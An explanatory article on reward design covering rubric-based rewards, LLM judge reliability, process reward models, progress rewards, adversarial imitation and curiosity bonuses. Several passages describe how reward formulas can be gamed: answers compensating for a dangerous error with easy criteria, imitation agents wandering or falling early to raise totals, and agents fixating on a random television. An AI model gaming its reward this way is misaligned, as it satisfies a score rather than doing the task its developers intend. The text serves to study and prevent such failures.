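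A rubric splits the judgement into criteria, each with a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge model answers yes or no to each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of those marked yes. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one score, which brings back the problems of ratings.

Explicit formulas differ in how they treat penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each penalty the answer avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

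For the painkiller question, a rubric might give 5 points for the right limit, 2 for a warning about liver damage, 2 for a warning that other medicines may contain the same drug, and 1 for plain language, with a penalty of 5 for an invented source.

| Answer | Penalties subtracted | Credit for avoided penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Right limit in dense jargon, no warnings | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dangerous limit, everything else right | 0.50 | 0.67 |
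| Everything right, but with an invented source | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0.33 |

On a single prompt, the two formulas differ only by an offset and a scale, as long as no score reaches the limits. The offset depends on how many penalties the prompt's rubric contains, so an empty answer can score 0 on one prompt and 0.33 on another. *Rubrics as Rewards* normalises the totals to make prompts with different rubrics comparable. This gives the rewards a common range, but a mediocre answer will still score high on a rubric full of easy criteria.

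The table also shows what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation, where an answer makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One of the paper's alternatives is to group criteria that must all hold. If the limit and both warnings form one item worth 9 points, the dangerous answer drops to 0.10 under the first formula. But the correct answer in dense jargon drops to 0, below the dangerous one, because it lacks the warnings. For this rubric, it would be better to set the total to zero whenever the limit is wrong and keep the other criteria separate.

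*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that replacing each yes or no with the judge's probability of "yes" restores few of the finer differences between responses, because confident judgements end up so close to 0 or 1 that the result is still almost binary. The paper instead estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group of responses and flattens only the scores beyond them. This keeps more of the differences within a group, but the same raw score can get different rewards in different groups.

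Even a well-designed formula fails if the judge's verdicts don't depend on the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) applied a form of edit test to a medical benchmark. For each of 493 criteria, a language model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Some of the generated answers and criteria may have been faulty, and larger judges may do better. A developer can run the same test on any judge before training with it.

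Rewriting unclear criteria can make verdicts more stable without making them more accurate. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification before grading, and finds that reordering or paraphrasing the rubric then changes the results less. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), however, clarifying rubrics without human labels made judge models agree more with one another but no more with people. A developer should therefore check revised criteria against human verdicts, not only against a second judge.

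### Three meanings of a step score

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge. Guessing often succeeds because there are only two possible verdicts. To address this, the paper gives a judge extra reward during training when its verdict is right and its main arguments match the human critique.

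A step scorer, usually called a process reward model, scores every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. A high score can mean that the step is correct, that the solution will probably end in the right answer, or that the step raised the probability of that outcome.

For example, a policy has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and initially reaches the right answer in 50% of attempts.

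1. It pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and notes that each pair adds up to 101.
2. It remarks that 101 is an odd number.
3. It counts 50 pairs and multiplies 50 by 101 to get 5,050.

| Step | Is the step correct? | Chance of a right final answer | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

The second step is true but useless, and it scores 1, 0.80 or 0 depending on what a step score means. If the reward for a solution is the sum of its step scores, ten such steps would add 10 points under the first meaning, 8 under the second and none under the third. Scores with either of the first two meanings are therefore suitable for checking a solution, for example by finding its lowest-scoring step, but dangerous to add up as a reward.

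What a step scorer's score means depends on the labels it was trained on. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. To avoid paying for labels, many developers have a model finish each partial solution several times and record the share of right answers. That share estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A strong model may correct an earlier mistake, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that scorers trained on such estimates were worse at finding wrong steps than scorers trained on labels from people or a judge model.

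Progress is even harder to estimate because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. With eight completions before and eight after the remark in step 2, the standard error of the measured progress is 0.20, as large as the true progress in step 3. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 128 completions at each point.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should measure how much the step changes the chance of success, as in the last column. They add that this chance should be the success rate of a different model from the one being trained, which they call the prover. A step reward based on the success rate of the model being trained would only enlarge the update that the final reward already produces.

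The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak for the problem. A prover that solves it 99% of the time from any starting point, or one that always fails, shows almost no progress after a good step. A prover between these extremes can show which steps help, and Setlur and colleagues found that a weaker prover can improve a stronger policy. They trained scorers to predict this progress and combined the predictions with the policy's own chance of success. When the scorer guided a search among partial solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with a reward model that judges only final answers. In policy training, the method reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples, and its final accuracy was more than 6% higher.

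These results support rewarding progress in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They don't show how to define progress for an essay, which has no agreed final answer. The reward also depends on the choice of prover, so a large progress score means that a step helped that prover, but the step may not help other readers or models.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested the second meaning, the chance of success, by comparing step scores with the share of completions that reached the right answer. Existing scorers often overestimated that chance, especially when a small model finished the solution. A score of 0.80 might therefore be accurate for the model that produced the training labels but far too high for another.

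The error matters when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If the true success rate is 80%, two attempts give a 96% chance of at least one right answer, but if it is 40%, reaching 95% takes six attempts. Park and colleagues retrained the scorers to predict quantiles of the success rate, which give a cautious lower estimate as well as a typical one. This reduced the calibration error and let the system make fewer attempts on easy problems while largely keeping its accuracy. Developers have to refit this correction, as they would a temperature, when the policy or the kind of problem changes.

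### Imitation rewards that pay for time

Learned rewards can also have the wrong sign. In adversarial imitation, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a given action in a given situation came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward when $D$ is high. The reward is meant to measure how closely the agent's behavior matches the expert's.

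One common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. This reward is always positive. Suppose an expert finishes a task in 10 steps. An agent that copies the expert perfectly gets $D = 0.5$, earns 0.69 per step and collects 6.9 in total. An agent that wanders for 100 steps with $D = 0.1$ earns only 0.105 per step but collects 10.5. The reward correctly ranks single actions by how closely they resemble the expert's, yet the agent that never finishes collects the higher total.

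The alternative $\log D$ is always negative and has the opposite effect. If the expert walks for 100 steps without falling, a perfect copy receives a total reward of −69. An agent that moves badly and falls after five steps receives −11.5, so falling early gives a higher total. To test for this problem, a developer can replace the discriminator's reward with a constant of the same sign. Any skill the agent still acquires comes from the reward's effect on episode length, not from the expert.

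Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified the cause in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Standard training code assigns a value of zero to everything after an episode ends, although zero is the worst possible value when all rewards are positive and the best when all are negative. To fix this, the paper adds an artificial final state that lasts for the remaining time, and trains the discriminator on it too. In the first example, the agent that finishes after 10 steps then also earns 0.69 for each of the remaining 90 steps, because the expert spent those steps in the final state too. Its total is 69, compared with the wanderer's 10.5.

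On average, the complete method needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods. Most of that saving comes from reusing past experience, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of correcting the bias. The correction also relies on recordings that show how episodes really end. If a recording stops only because time ran out, labelling that moment as the final state would teach the agent that the expert chose to stop there.

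### Curiosity bonuses that pay for noise

An agent exploring a game may go a long time without scoring a point, so developers sometimes add a bonus for novelty. They commonly train a network to predict what the agent will see next and use the prediction error as the bonus. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing a bonus, which pushes the agent towards new ones.

But an outcome can also be hard to predict because it is random. If the network predicts a coin toss as a number between 0 and 1, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 even after a million tosses. A new corridor might give a bonus of 1 on the first visit and almost nothing by the tenth, so an agent that maximises the bonus would eventually leave the corridor and toss the coin forever.

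Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent then learned to reach the goal far more slowly. Prediction errors are also never negative, so the bonus encourages long episodes, as a positive imitation reward does. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal from training.

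A second paper from the same year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* by Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov, changes what the network has to predict. A fixed network with random weights converts the current observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. Because the same observation always gives the same numbers, the error on a familiar image can fall to nearly zero even if nobody could have predicted when the image would appear. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

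This works for a television with a limited number of channels, because the agent eventually sees them all. A screen that shows new static every time can keep producing a bonus, since each image really is new. The size of the bonus also varies between games and shrinks during training, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of its spread before adding it to the game's own reward. The division keeps the two rewards in proportion, but it doesn't separate bonuses for static from bonuses for finding an unexplored room.
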